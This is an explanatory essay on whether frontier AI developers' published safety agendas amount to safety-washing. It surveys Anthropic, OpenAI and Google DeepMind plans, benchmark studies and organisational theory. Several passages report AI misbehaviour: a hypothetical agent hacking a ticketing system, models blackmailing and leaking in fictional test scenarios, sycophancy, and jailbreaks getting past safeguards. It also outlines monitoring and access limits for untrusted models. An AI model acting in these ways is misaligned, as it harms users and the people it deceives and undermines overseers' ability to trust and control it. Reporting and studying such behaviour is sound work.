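# Safety-washing charges against frontier AI developers' published safety agendas

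## What frontier developers have published about safety, and what critics charge

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, studied these three because they were arguably the leading developers, with the largest publicly known training runs, and noted that each was founded partly to reduce large-scale AI risks. All three publish plans for keeping their systems safe. Critics charge that these plans help a company's reputation, hiring and standing with regulators more than they guide its research. This charge is called safety-washing, by analogy with greenwashing, and means that a company presents itself or its work as more devoted to safety than it is.

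The technical term "alignment" recurs in both the developers' plans and the complaints about them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines it as the work of "making AI systems behave as intended and responsive to human oversight". *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of misalignment, in which an AI system asked to book cinema tickets does so in a way the person would never have approved, by hacking into the ticketing software to take seats that other people already hold.

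Compute, short for computing power, means the specialised chips on which models train and run, and the time those chips spend working. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic named computation, training data and better algorithms as main ingredients of AI progress, and noted that the amount of computation going into the largest models had been growing tenfold a year. Safety research also uses compute, since much of it involves training and testing models. Chips running a safety experiment are not training the next product, so outsiders look at how a company allocates compute for a sign of its priorities.

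### Agendas and frameworks

Frontier developers publish two kinds of safety document that are easy to confuse. A safety agenda states which safety problems a developer will research, by what methods and sometimes with what resources. A safety framework is a policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A company departs from its agenda by not doing the research, but it breaks its framework only if a model crosses a capability threshold and the company does not respond as promised.

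Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the threshold it calls High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches the threshold called Critical during development, OpenAI also requires safeguards at that stage, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

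Frameworks have become common, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The report adds that most such risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices legal requirements. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond what the law now requires. Agendas have no comparable body of law or custom, and their form varies much more.

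### The agendas of 2023 and 2025

Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety", published in March 2023, starts from the premise that nobody knows how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. In its optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, the problem has no solution, and Anthropic described its role as gathering the evidence and sounding the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent dangerous systems from being developed.

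Anthropic could not tell which scenario was true, so it proposed a "portfolio approach" with six lines of research. The boldest was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a neural network into algorithms that people can read. Another was scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise AI systems whose work people can no longer judge unaided. The other four were training models on sound processes and not only on results, tracing how models generalise from their training data, deliberately creating dangerous traits in small models to study them, and measuring effects on society. Anthropic set no deadline or budget for any of these, and described its plans as "short-term bets that we are prepared to alter as we learn more".

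In the same post, Anthropic also defended building frontier models at all. It argued that some of the worst problems may arise only in systems near human level and that some safety methods work only on large models, so a safety laboratory that stays far behind the frontier cannot do the work that matters. The company conceded a trade-off, since research done for safety's sake might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Critics often return to this passage because it makes commercial-scale model building part of the safety plan.

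Four months later, OpenAI made a much more definite promise. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed the company to solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years, by July 2027. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. To align this first system, OpenAI would develop a training method for tasks that people find hard to evaluate and check the resulting model with automated searches for bad behaviour and suspicious internals. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to confirm that its techniques caught them. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to the effort.

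OpenAI defined success as providing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community that the problem is solved. It expected its priorities to "evolve substantially" and said that success was not guaranteed. The announcement was also a job advertisement. Under the heading "Join us", OpenAI told machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment that this was the time to switch.

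Google DeepMind set out its safety agenda for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, in a long technical paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. In it, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) address harms severe enough to "significantly harm humanity" and sort the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They set mistakes aside because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most of them. They also set aside structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, because these call for norms or institutions that a single developer can hardly supply.

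Shah and colleagues propose preventing misuse by finding out which dangerous capabilities a model has and then keeping bad actors away from them. The company puts this into practice through its Frontier Safety Framework. To counter misalignment, they propose that developers try to train a model that has the right aims and, in case that fails, also limit its access and monitor its actions, as a security department would with an employee it did not trust. They think it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they favour measures that engineers can quickly add to current training methods over approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees that may not be ready in time. They call their approach exploratory.

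### The versions of 2026

Anthropic has since made its safety agenda part of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first issued in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023) and completely rewrote in February 2026. The rewrite introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has a chapter on the roadmap. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant roadmap goals once its models reach the threshold for automating research and development, whatever its competitors do.

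In the roadmap as it stood on 19 October 2026, Anthropic listed five goals with target dates:

- a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies (15 December 2026);
- fully automated investigation of attacks that misuse its models (1 January 2027);
- centralised records of all critical AI development inside the company, with AI searching them for trouble (1 January 2027);
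- policy options for targeting the pace of AI development, or an explanation of why it decided against publishing any (15 January 2027);
- a broad hardening of its security (1 July 2027).

Anthropic hopes that publishing such goals will act as a "forcing function" on its own departments and prompt other developers to publish theirs. This list gives no target date for alignment, the main subject of the 2023 agenda. Anthropic retired its alignment goal "in its current form" that same day. It reported that it had done much of the work, some of it less extensively than intended, and that it wanted to think about which goals are most effective. It still plans to keep public the current version of Claude's Constitution, which describes how its models should behave.

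In August 2026 OpenAI described three safeguards for its more capable models (monitoring, alignment and security), said it had temporarily slowed scaling to strengthen them, and announced that it would extend its Preparedness Framework. In September its chief scientist published a personal essay, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, about the prospect of machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*) paraphrases Pachocki as saying that alignment is the core problem of AI research, and that OpenAI will unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed but cannot manage the danger alone.

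Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases, of the kind other safety-critical industries use, an "aspirational north star". The most recent text, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November), covers containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Compared with the 2023 announcement, these texts focus more on safeguards around particular models and less on solving a scientific problem by a given date.

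Google DeepMind has published a road map for guarding against rogue AI agents inside the company. Kahn (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* that the road map was labelled "v0.1" and was meant to join the Frontier Safety Framework once it matures.

### Who makes the charge

People who accuse frontier developers of safety-washing, or of something close to it, do not all mean the same thing.

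Former employees tend to complain about the race between AI companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and the industry in September 2026 because he feared that the companies are racing to build self-improving systems nobody will be able to control. This accusation of recklessness could be correct even if a company follows its research agenda exactly.

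Outside researchers and commentators more often criticize the texts themselves. In *Anthropic*, a set of reading notes on "Core Views", Matuschak objects that the post doesn't discuss anyone's incentives, although founders, funders and employees all face strong incentives to accelerate. If Anthropic claims that it will resist them, he writes, the claim "needs extended justification". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company has promised too little. He points out that the roadmap contains public goals but no commitments, and concludes that almost nothing meaningful now binds Anthropic's decisions about releasing models. Promises that loose are hard to break, so his criticism is nearly the opposite of an accusation of hypocrisy.

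Journalists compare what developers say with what they do, or with their later statements. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, set Pachocki's call for a slowdown beside OpenAI's report on the same day that AI agents did 3.1 workdays of labour for each human workday. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a new clause under which the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That criticism concerns the framework, and it reflects on OpenAI's safety agenda only if one assumes that a developer who loosens its framework will also neglect its agenda.

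Finally, some critics think the warnings of extinction are themselves marketing. In their view, warning that a product might end humanity is also a way to boast about its power, and it draws attention away from harms AI already causes. They can find support in the agendas, such as the 2023 announcement in which OpenAI called superintelligence "the most impactful technology humanity has ever invented" and almost immediately added that it could lead to human extinction. These critics would think a company was still advertising even if it used all the compute it had promised for work on superintelligence. Unlike Coxon, who wants the danger taken more seriously, they want the companies to stop talking about it.

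### The charge as an argument

Beneath these complaints lies an argument that one can state in general form and test. It has three premises.

1. Publishing a safety agenda brings a company benefits whether or not the company follows it.
2. The company's conduct falls short of the agenda.
3. Positioning, that is, publishing the agenda mainly for its effect on reputation, recruiting or regulation, explains the shortfall better than the alternatives do.

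The conclusion is only that the agenda was probably positioning, because this is an inference to the best explanation and a better explanation could still emerge.

The critic's first premise is that a company can gain some of the reputational benefits of safety research merely by announcing it. Delaney and colleagues count reputation among the incentives companies have to do this research, since a good name for safety probably makes it easier to attract talent and customers. This alone implies nothing about any particular company, because a sincere developer would enjoy the same benefits.

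How the second premise applies depends on what the company promised. A company can clearly fail to provide a promised share of compute or miss a four-year deadline. It is much harder for a company to fall short of a portfolio of bets that it reserved the right to change. A critic who says that Anthropic departed from "Core Views" has to explain why dropping a line of research was not a use of the flexibility the company announced. Coxon's complaint fits the premise only if racing ahead is considered inconsistent with the spirit of any safety agenda, which is a broad reading.

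Most of the disagreement is over the third premise, because shortfalls have many causes. The research may have failed, the evidence may have changed, or competition may have weakened a plan that its publishers meant to follow. OpenAI says it designs its agents to keep people in the loop, but Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, predicts "dramatic competitive pressures to compromise on that". If he is right, the company will break a promise it made sincerely. To support the charge, a critic has to show that the record fits positioning better than it fits explanations like these, and has to do so separately for each agenda. OpenAI's 2023 announcement and Google DeepMind's 2025 paper had different authors and made different promises, so a verdict on one does not apply to the other.

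## What safety-washing means and how it differs from lying, failure and drift

Adam Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing" in July 2022, in a short online essay for people interested in AI alignment. One reader replied that people in AI ethics had used it as early as 2018. Scholl modelled the word on greenwashing, in which a company presents itself or its products as better for the environment than they are. His essay opens with the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Scholl says Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements that feature it as evidence of environmental stewardship.

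Scholl expected the same in alignment, because people have reasons to present their projects as part of a field that attracts money and attention. Scholl's example was a new company that planned to train transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to use every API in the world (an API is an interface that lets one program operate another). The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the reasoning, the work would gather feedback about people's preferences and help AI systems act in the physical world, as people often want them to. Scholl guessed that the project would do safety more harm than good, but had not spoken to anyone at the company and acknowledged that the guess might be wrong.

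Nothing in this example suggests that the founders doubted their own argument. Scholl complained that it was weak and convenient, and much of the later disagreement about the word "safety-washing" is over whether that is enough to justify the charge.

In 2023 Lizka Vaintrob defined safety-washing by companies as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when this is not so. Vaintrob compared it to humanewashing, in which a meat or egg producer puts a picture of a rustic farm on its packaging but still keeps its animals in an industrial shed. An AI company could similarly choose whichever approach to safety suits it, or say "safety" when it means other things the public wants, such as unbiased answers. It could also set up a safety team and show it to journalists but give it little power. Vaintrob's list also includes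 promoting the idea that safety concerns are crazy. This example fits the definition poorly, because a company that does this gives up the chance to look devoted to safety.

Vaintrob's list of harms begins with people who believe the company's safety claims. They lose track of which work matters, they may work for or fund a company they would otherwise avoid, and they feel safer than they should. The company then has less reason to do difficult safety work, because it already has the approval that work would earn.

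### The corporate sense and the benchmark sense

Accusations in Vaintrob's sense are still common. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI development. Legum (2026) then called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own models.

Machine learning researchers also use the word in a narrower sense. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as passing off capability gains as safety progress. The paper focuses on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. If a model does better on a safety benchmark merely because it is larger, its developer can announce a safety advance without having done any safety research.

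To see how many benchmarks allow this, Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Their capability score was the first principal component, the weighted combination of test scores that varied most across the models, and it captured about 71 per cent of the variation. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed with a Spearman correlation, where 100 per cent means the same order and −100 per cent the reverse.

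ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, correlated with capability at 82 per cent, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, at 81 per cent. The capability tests correlated with one another at only 68 per cent on average, so these two safety benchmarks appeared to measure capability. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, correlated with capability at −31 per cent. A sycophancy benchmark correlated at −67 per cent, which means that more capable models were more inclined to repeat a user's preferred answer. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They named Google DeepMind as a developer that had reported one such test, the unambiguous part of BBQ, as a safety result. BBQ tests social bias, and it included the unambiguous questions only for comparison with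 the ambiguous ones.

Later research supports part of this and complicates the rest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that separates honesty from accuracy and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used 53 models and 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for ethics, bias and some other safety concepts agreed more with capability benchmarks than with each other. BBQ's accuracy score tracked reasoning more closely than it tracked other measures of bias. It is still often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so the practice that Ren and colleagues criticised in 2024 has continued.

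Capability and safety are less consistently related for agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared general knowledge scores with other behaviour in up to 22 models. Models with more knowledge tended to succeed at more tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but knowledge had almost no relation to resisting jailbreaks (0.08). More knowledgeable models also tended to blackmail and leak more in fictional scenarios (−0.44 between knowledge and avoiding these behaviours), though the correlation weakened to −0.16 in a wider set of 40 models. The researchers also found a fault in R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents at work. A program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

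A company can safety-wash in one sense without doing so in the other. It could report only benchmarks unrelated to capability and still underfund its safety team, while a company with a well-funded team might report TruthfulQA scores out of habit. Ren and colleagues list corporate public relations among the sources of the problem, along with researchers who embellish grant applications and a custom of treating whatever a safety team publishes as safety research. Their correlations can show that a test result is misleading, but not whether a company follows its agenda, which is what the charge against published agendas concerns. That charge therefore relies on the corporate sense.

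### Lying, broken promises and honest failure

Lying means asserting something one believes to be false in order to deceive, but safety-washing doesn't require a false statement. Chevron's butterflies exist, and a developer can likewise describe its safety research accurately while letting readers overestimate how much of the company's effort goes into it. A developer can also safety-wash by lying, but this is probably riskier because a false statement is easier to expose than a misleading emphasis.

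The law can apply to misleading statements too. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, cites an Associated Press report that eight American state attorneys general have sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceiving consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. Neely points out that they argue the company's statements were misleading, which doesn't depend on the model being dangerous. No court has yet tested the claims.

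Breaking a promise also differs from safety-washing. A company breaks a promise when it commits to something and does not do it, and it can do this openly. Anthropic, for example, announced that it was retiring its alignment goal. Readers of the announcement know more or less where the company stands, even if they think the decision was wrong. A company can also safety-wash without promising anything, through the general impression it gives.

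Honest failure means that a company did the work but did not succeed. Research agendas should fail fairly often, because they address problems without known solutions. If OpenAI had supplied the compute it promised in 2023 and still missed its deadline, it would have failed without misleading anyone about its commitment. An outsider has to look at what a company put into the research to tell honest failure from safety-washing, because the results may be equally poor in both cases.

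### Decoupling

Sociologists have studied gaps between policy and practice for half a century, mostly without assuming that anyone is dishonest. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society regards them as proper. A hospital, university or firm with the expected departments and procedures gains legitimacy, which brings money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the departments improve its work. Meyer and Rowan's examples include safety departments and safety programmes. They also noted that No Smoking signs protect an organisation against charges of negligence even if no one enforces them.

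Such structures often get in the way of daily work, and the rules that society expects can contradict one another. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations cope by decoupling, which means keeping a formal policy while letting actual activity diverge from it. Managers leave the work to professionals without looking closely. They state goals vaguely, so that a hospital undertakes to treat patients, not to cure them. Data on results disappear from view, and inspection becomes a ceremony. Accreditors and governing boards help, because they would often rather accept credentials than check performance. Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan regarded this confidence as "in no way fraudulent" and even allowed that it may get the best efforts out of the staff.

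Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, drew on studies of Swedish local government to describe a more active version. Organisations that face groups with incompatible demands can answer one group with talk, another with decisions and a third with what they produce. In one city, the leading politicians put a new school at the top of a list of 44 investments before an election and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the vote, they moved it to next to last. The following year's budget left it out, and of the many projects the politicians had supported, the city carried out only a new Town Hall that year.

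Brunsson called this hypocrisy, without meaning that each politician was a hypocrite. Different departments and groups produce the talk, the decisions and the products, so an organisation can be inconsistent even if each member is consistent. *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (Brunsson, 1989) develops this theme, describing how an organisation can benefit from systematic conflict between its ideology and its actions.

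The two theories predict different things about a frontier developer. If Meyer and Rowan are right, its safety agenda may sit beside the business, admired and unexamined. Brunsson thought that talk compensates for action, so an organisation can act one way more easily when it speaks the other way. A company under pressure from investors to build faster should then talk more about caution as it builds more. Brunsson would predict a contrast like the one Constantin drew between Pachocki's call for a slowdown and OpenAI's use of AI agents, though an ordinary disagreement between colleagues could also produce it.

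Decoupling is therefore broader than safety-washing. A policy unknown outside the company can be decoupled from practice, but it cannot make the company look good. Decoupling also has to last. An agenda that has waited three months for its budget is late, and the sociologists' term applies only once the delay has become normal. Whether any developer's agenda has reached that point is an empirical question.

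### Whether safety-washing requires intent

Alignment researchers have argued about whether safety-washing has to be deliberate. In an online exchange about papers from Anthropic's fellows programme, in which junior researchers work under experienced mentors, one participant held that "accidental safetywashing" makes as little sense as accidental first-degree murder. On this view, calling a paper safety-washing attacks its authors' motives, and critics should call a paper bad if that is all they mean. Another participant answered that greenwashing has never required conscious deceit, since people who do harm have mostly persuaded themselves that they are doing good. A statistician at a tobacco company, for example, has probably found a way to think of the work as honest.

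Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. It differs from lying because the person sincerely believes the convenient conclusion, and from a simple mistake because the errors lean one way. Among a company's safety researchers, it would show up as a run of misjudgements that all favour the company's products or reputation. A single misjudgement proves little, as the researcher may just be wrong. The first participant stressed this point, arguing that a hidden motive is an extra hypothesis that needs extra evidence. The other side replied that a bias towards the employer's interest is not unusual when billions of dollars are at stake.

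Both sides have a point, because they use the word to mean different things. If safety-washing means presenting a company as more devoted to safety than it is, a company can do it without intending to. A shop whose scales read heavy overcharges its customers even if the shopkeeper doesn't know. Ren and colleagues, who use the word in their own sense, don't require intent either. They write that people can exploit the ambiguity of "AI safety" "intentionally or not".

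A charge of positioning does require a purpose, because it is a claim about why a company published its agenda. But no single person needs to have held that purpose. Suppose researchers draft several plans out of conviction, the communications department promotes the one that will please regulators most, and the finance department funds none of them. Nobody has planned a deception, yet the agenda is public mainly because of its effect on an audience. One test is whether the company would have published the same agenda if it had expected no goodwill, applicants or political credit in return. Some companies might, for instance to have other researchers criticise the plan or to push competitors to match it.

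How much a company is to blame is a separate question. A company that did not notice the gap between its agenda and its conduct has been careless, but it has much more excuse than one that keeps advertising the agenda after its own staff have pointed out the gap. A critic can show that positioning best explains the shortfall, which is the third premise of the charge, without proving that any particular executive lied.

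### Four test cases

An agenda is sincere, in the sense that matters to outsiders, if its publisher intends to follow it and it changes what the company does. Either condition can hold without the other, and the definition of safety-washing has to cover those cases.

A developer's leaders might sincerely intend to carry out their safety agenda but never give the team the chips and staff it needs. For the first few months, this is poor management. If recruiters and lobbyists are still citing the agenda two years later, the company is presenting itself as more devoted to safety than it is, which is safety-washing despite the leaders' good intentions. It is not positioning, because the leaders published the agenda in order to carry it out. The critic's second premise would hold, but the third would fail. However, the longer the leaders refuse to fund the agenda, the more reasonable it becomes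 to doubt how firmly they intend to follow it.

In the reverse case, a company that cares only about its image publishes an agenda, funds it in full because it expects journalists to check, and produces good research. This is positioning, but the company's conduct does not fall short of the agenda, so the charge fails at the second premise. The company may still exaggerate how much it cares. Scholl saw this possibility in hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels, which saves the hotel laundry costs and probably helps the environment slightly. For anyone who mainly wants the research done, the cynical company is better than the well-meaning one in the previous case. Its motive still matters because it affects whether the research will continue. Scholl suspected that Chevron would care less about butterflies if environmental regulations cost it less, and a company that does safety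 research for its image can be expected to stop when outsiders lose interest.

The case of sincere researchers whose employer uses their work as publicity is probably the most common of the four, and it causes the most bad feeling. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* calls it "align-washing", and warns that AI companies will use alignment work to market themselves as safety-conscious and so avoid stricter safety mandates. Brunsson's account explains how this can happen without anyone in the laboratory being dishonest. The accusation is against the company and need not question the researchers' sincerity, even if some of them hear it that way. A company can also take pride in an interpretability result, and report it accurately, without safety-washing. It misleads when it presents the result as evidence that its products are safe, or that safety comes first in its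 budget, and the result shows neither.

In the remaining case, drift, a company writes an agenda in earnest, follows it for a while and later abandons it, often gradually. The company postpones one project for a product launch, does not replace a researcher who leaves, and after enough such decisions the agenda no longer describes its work. Drift does not make the original publication dishonest. If the company withdraws the agenda or says that its priorities have changed, it has changed its mind openly. If it leaves the agenda on its website and refers regulators to it, it is safety-washing, which began at about the time the work stopped rather than at publication.

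### The objection that nobody can measure safety work

One reader of Vaintrob's post objected that the comparison with greenwashing fails because nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. Anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions or see how a farm treats its animals, but nobody can say objectively that a company is doing AI safety wrong. The reader feared that the word "safety-washing" would be used to attack people who disagree about the best approach. The reader gave the example of a researcher who finds the arguments that AI could cause human extinction flimsy and therefore works on bias and other present harms. That researcher believes this work makes AI safer, but might still look like a safety-washer according to Vaintrob's list of tactics.

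Vaintrob accepted the worry about bludgeons but doubted that people know the correct approach to humane food or the climate either. Carbon dioxide can be measured in tonnes whoever emits it, but safety has no such unit. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety tests are normative, whereas ordinary tests are descriptive. GPT-5 is plainly more knowledgeable than GPT-2, but one may judge it less safe because that knowledge lets it help with weapon designs that were beyond the older model.

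The objection is decisive when a critic uses the word for research that they merely consider useless. Scholl's own example is vulnerable to it, because informed people could disagree about whether teaching a model to use every API helps with alignment. A critic who thinks that a developer has chosen a useless line of research should argue that instead. The objection has much less force when the critic compares a company with its own agenda. Anyone who can see the staff list can tell whether a company that promised to study interpretability has hired people to do so, even though it is hard to know whether interpretability is the right thing to study.

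Under this narrower standard, a developer that promises little will pass. The Midas Project, which tracks violations of and changes to company safety policies, complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the companies are also writing the standards by which others grade them. Outside graders can apply a common standard instead, as in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), where reviewers assess companies in six domains and gave Anthropic the highest overall grade. But their grades rest on judgements about what good safety work is, so the earlier objection applies to them in full.

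The lack of an agreed measure also helps companies that want to look better than they are. Meyer and Rowan listed research and development units, along with schools and government bureaucracies, among the organisations whose output is hard to appraise, and they expected such organisations to depend on appearances more than a factory does. Developers also try to shape what safety means. De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed the public safety statements of leading generative AI companies and found that the companies use them to establish their own authority and legitimacy, and to make an experimental approach to safety seem normal. A company that can persuade its audience to accept what it already does as the standard for adequate safety work has no need to exaggerate.

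## What a published safety agenda can gain a company

The critic's first premise is that a company benefits from publishing a safety agenda whether or not it follows the agenda. This requires someone outside the company to learn of the agenda, think better of the company as a result, and then help it, for example by buying its product, taking a job there or supporting the law it prefers. That person must also be unable or unwilling to check whether the company is doing the work. Customers, researchers and lawmakers differ in how well they can check, so the premise could hold for one group and fail for another.

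### Customers and investors

Delaney and colleagues sorted safety research into eleven kinds and considered whether each would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. As evidence that safety research improves reputation, they noted that majorities in recent surveys were concerned about AI risks and supported safety efforts. Safety research can also protect a company's reputation by making its model less likely to be involved in a large-scale accident or crime.

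The benefits vary greatly with the kind of research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique. It also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to insult users, so even a company that doesn't care about safety has good reason to use it. Debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a human judge, is too undeveloped to improve current products, and Delaney and colleagues thought it did less for a company's reputation. They expected incentives to stay weak in three areas where they had found few or no papers: small models with deliberately induced dangerous traits, the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, and systems that are safe by design.

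The 2023 agendas of Anthropic and OpenAI both include experiments on deliberately flawed models. A company that chose its topics purely to appeal to customers would probably have chosen others, even if a critic can object that promising such work takes almost no effort.

The incentives analysis supports the critic's premise only in part. Delaney and colleagues asked what a company gains by doing research, whereas the premise concerns what it gains by announcing it. If a company earns a good reputation because its chatbot rarely embarrasses it, that reputation depends on someone having done the research. The analysis also relies on reasoning about incentives, not measurements of customer behavior. It leaves out the values of founders and employees, partly because Delaney and colleagues could not tell how those values would affect the choice of research topics, so a critic can't cite it as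 evidence that incentives outweigh convictions.

Anthropic is most open about the commercial value of its safety work when it discusses business customers. Amodei told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to large firms, because "businesses value trust and reliability". A bank that uses a model to answer customers' questions wants one that follows instructions and keeps account details private, but it can test for this before it buys and does not need a plan for aligning superintelligence. A published agenda is more likely to matter for things the bank cannot test, such as how the company will behave when something goes wrong. There, the bank may take a serious-looking research programme as a good sign.

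Some commentators think a company can benefit just by talking about danger. The State of AI, a news site, argues that discussing existential risk was for years an easy way for Anthropic to set its product apart. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, calls it good public relations for Anthropic to loudly acknowledge the risks and occasionally support a safety law to prove it is serious, because this makes the company look trustworthy to a suspicious public. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes with evidence about what customers bought or why.

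There is also some evidence that customers dislike the safety measures they encounter. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) compared two product releases from early September. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, told customers that its new models would intervene 85 per cent less often on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60 per cent less often in cybersecurity. Fewer interventions need not mean less safety, because a more accurate filter would also raise fewer false alarms. Still, Anthropic evidently expected customers to welcome the change. A research agenda is commercially more attractive than a strict safeguard because it gives the company a reputation for caution without interrupting anybody's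 work.

Investors are a harder audience to please. Before its share sale in November 2026, Anthropic had to file a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator. On the cover, Anthropic tells prospective shareholders that it is a public benefit corporation, a legal form it calls consistent with its commitment to AI safety. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of others the company affects and against a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Later in the filing, in a passage that Lansing quotes, Anthropic warns that any safety-related controversy or incident, "whether actual or perceived", could seriously damage the business.

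This warning suggests that Anthropic regards its reputation for safety as an asset, though an airline with no special reputation for safety could write much the same about crashes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, and that it played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic thought that too much devotion to safety would put shareholders off. That would fit Brunsson's account, though a company can also emphasise different true things to different readers.

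We can't infer from these benefits why a company published its agenda. A restaurant owner whose clean kitchen attracts diners may still care about hygiene. To show that a company published its agenda for the sake of its image, a critic would have to find choices that help its image but make little sense for safety.

### Researchers

OpenAI used its 2023 announcement to recruit, and AI companies compete for researchers. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) cites reports of experienced AI researchers and engineers obtaining packages worth as much as $10 million, and says large technology companies also competed by offering access to thousands of the chips that AI research needs. An employer that also offers a sense of purpose has an advantage that competitors cannot easily match with money.

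Lazzaro's main example is Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team that OpenAI had set up to carry out its agenda. Leike resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month to lead a new team working on scalable oversight, automated alignment research and how a weaker system can supervise a stronger one. The job sounded almost identical to his old one. Lazzaro concluded that a "demonstrated commitment to safety" might become increasingly important in the competition for talent, and that Anthropic had gained the most from it so far.

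Leike's move is good evidence that some researchers care how seriously an employer takes safety, but weaker evidence that a published agenda wins them over. OpenAI lost him even though it had published the bolder plan of the two companies. He had seen from the inside how OpenAI treated his team. An applicant who has only read the announcement knows much less, so an unfulfilled agenda should help a company more with hiring researchers than with keeping them.

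Anthropic's early hiring is also hard to attribute to a published agenda. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, and Nolan reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. Many belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. Respected figures in the safety community advised engineers to apply, as did 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. These recommendations were very valuable for recruiting and cost Anthropic nothing. But the company did not publish "Core Views on AI Safety" until March 2023, so its first employees cannot have come because of it. They came because of the founders' reputation and stated mission, which a published agenda can only reinforce.

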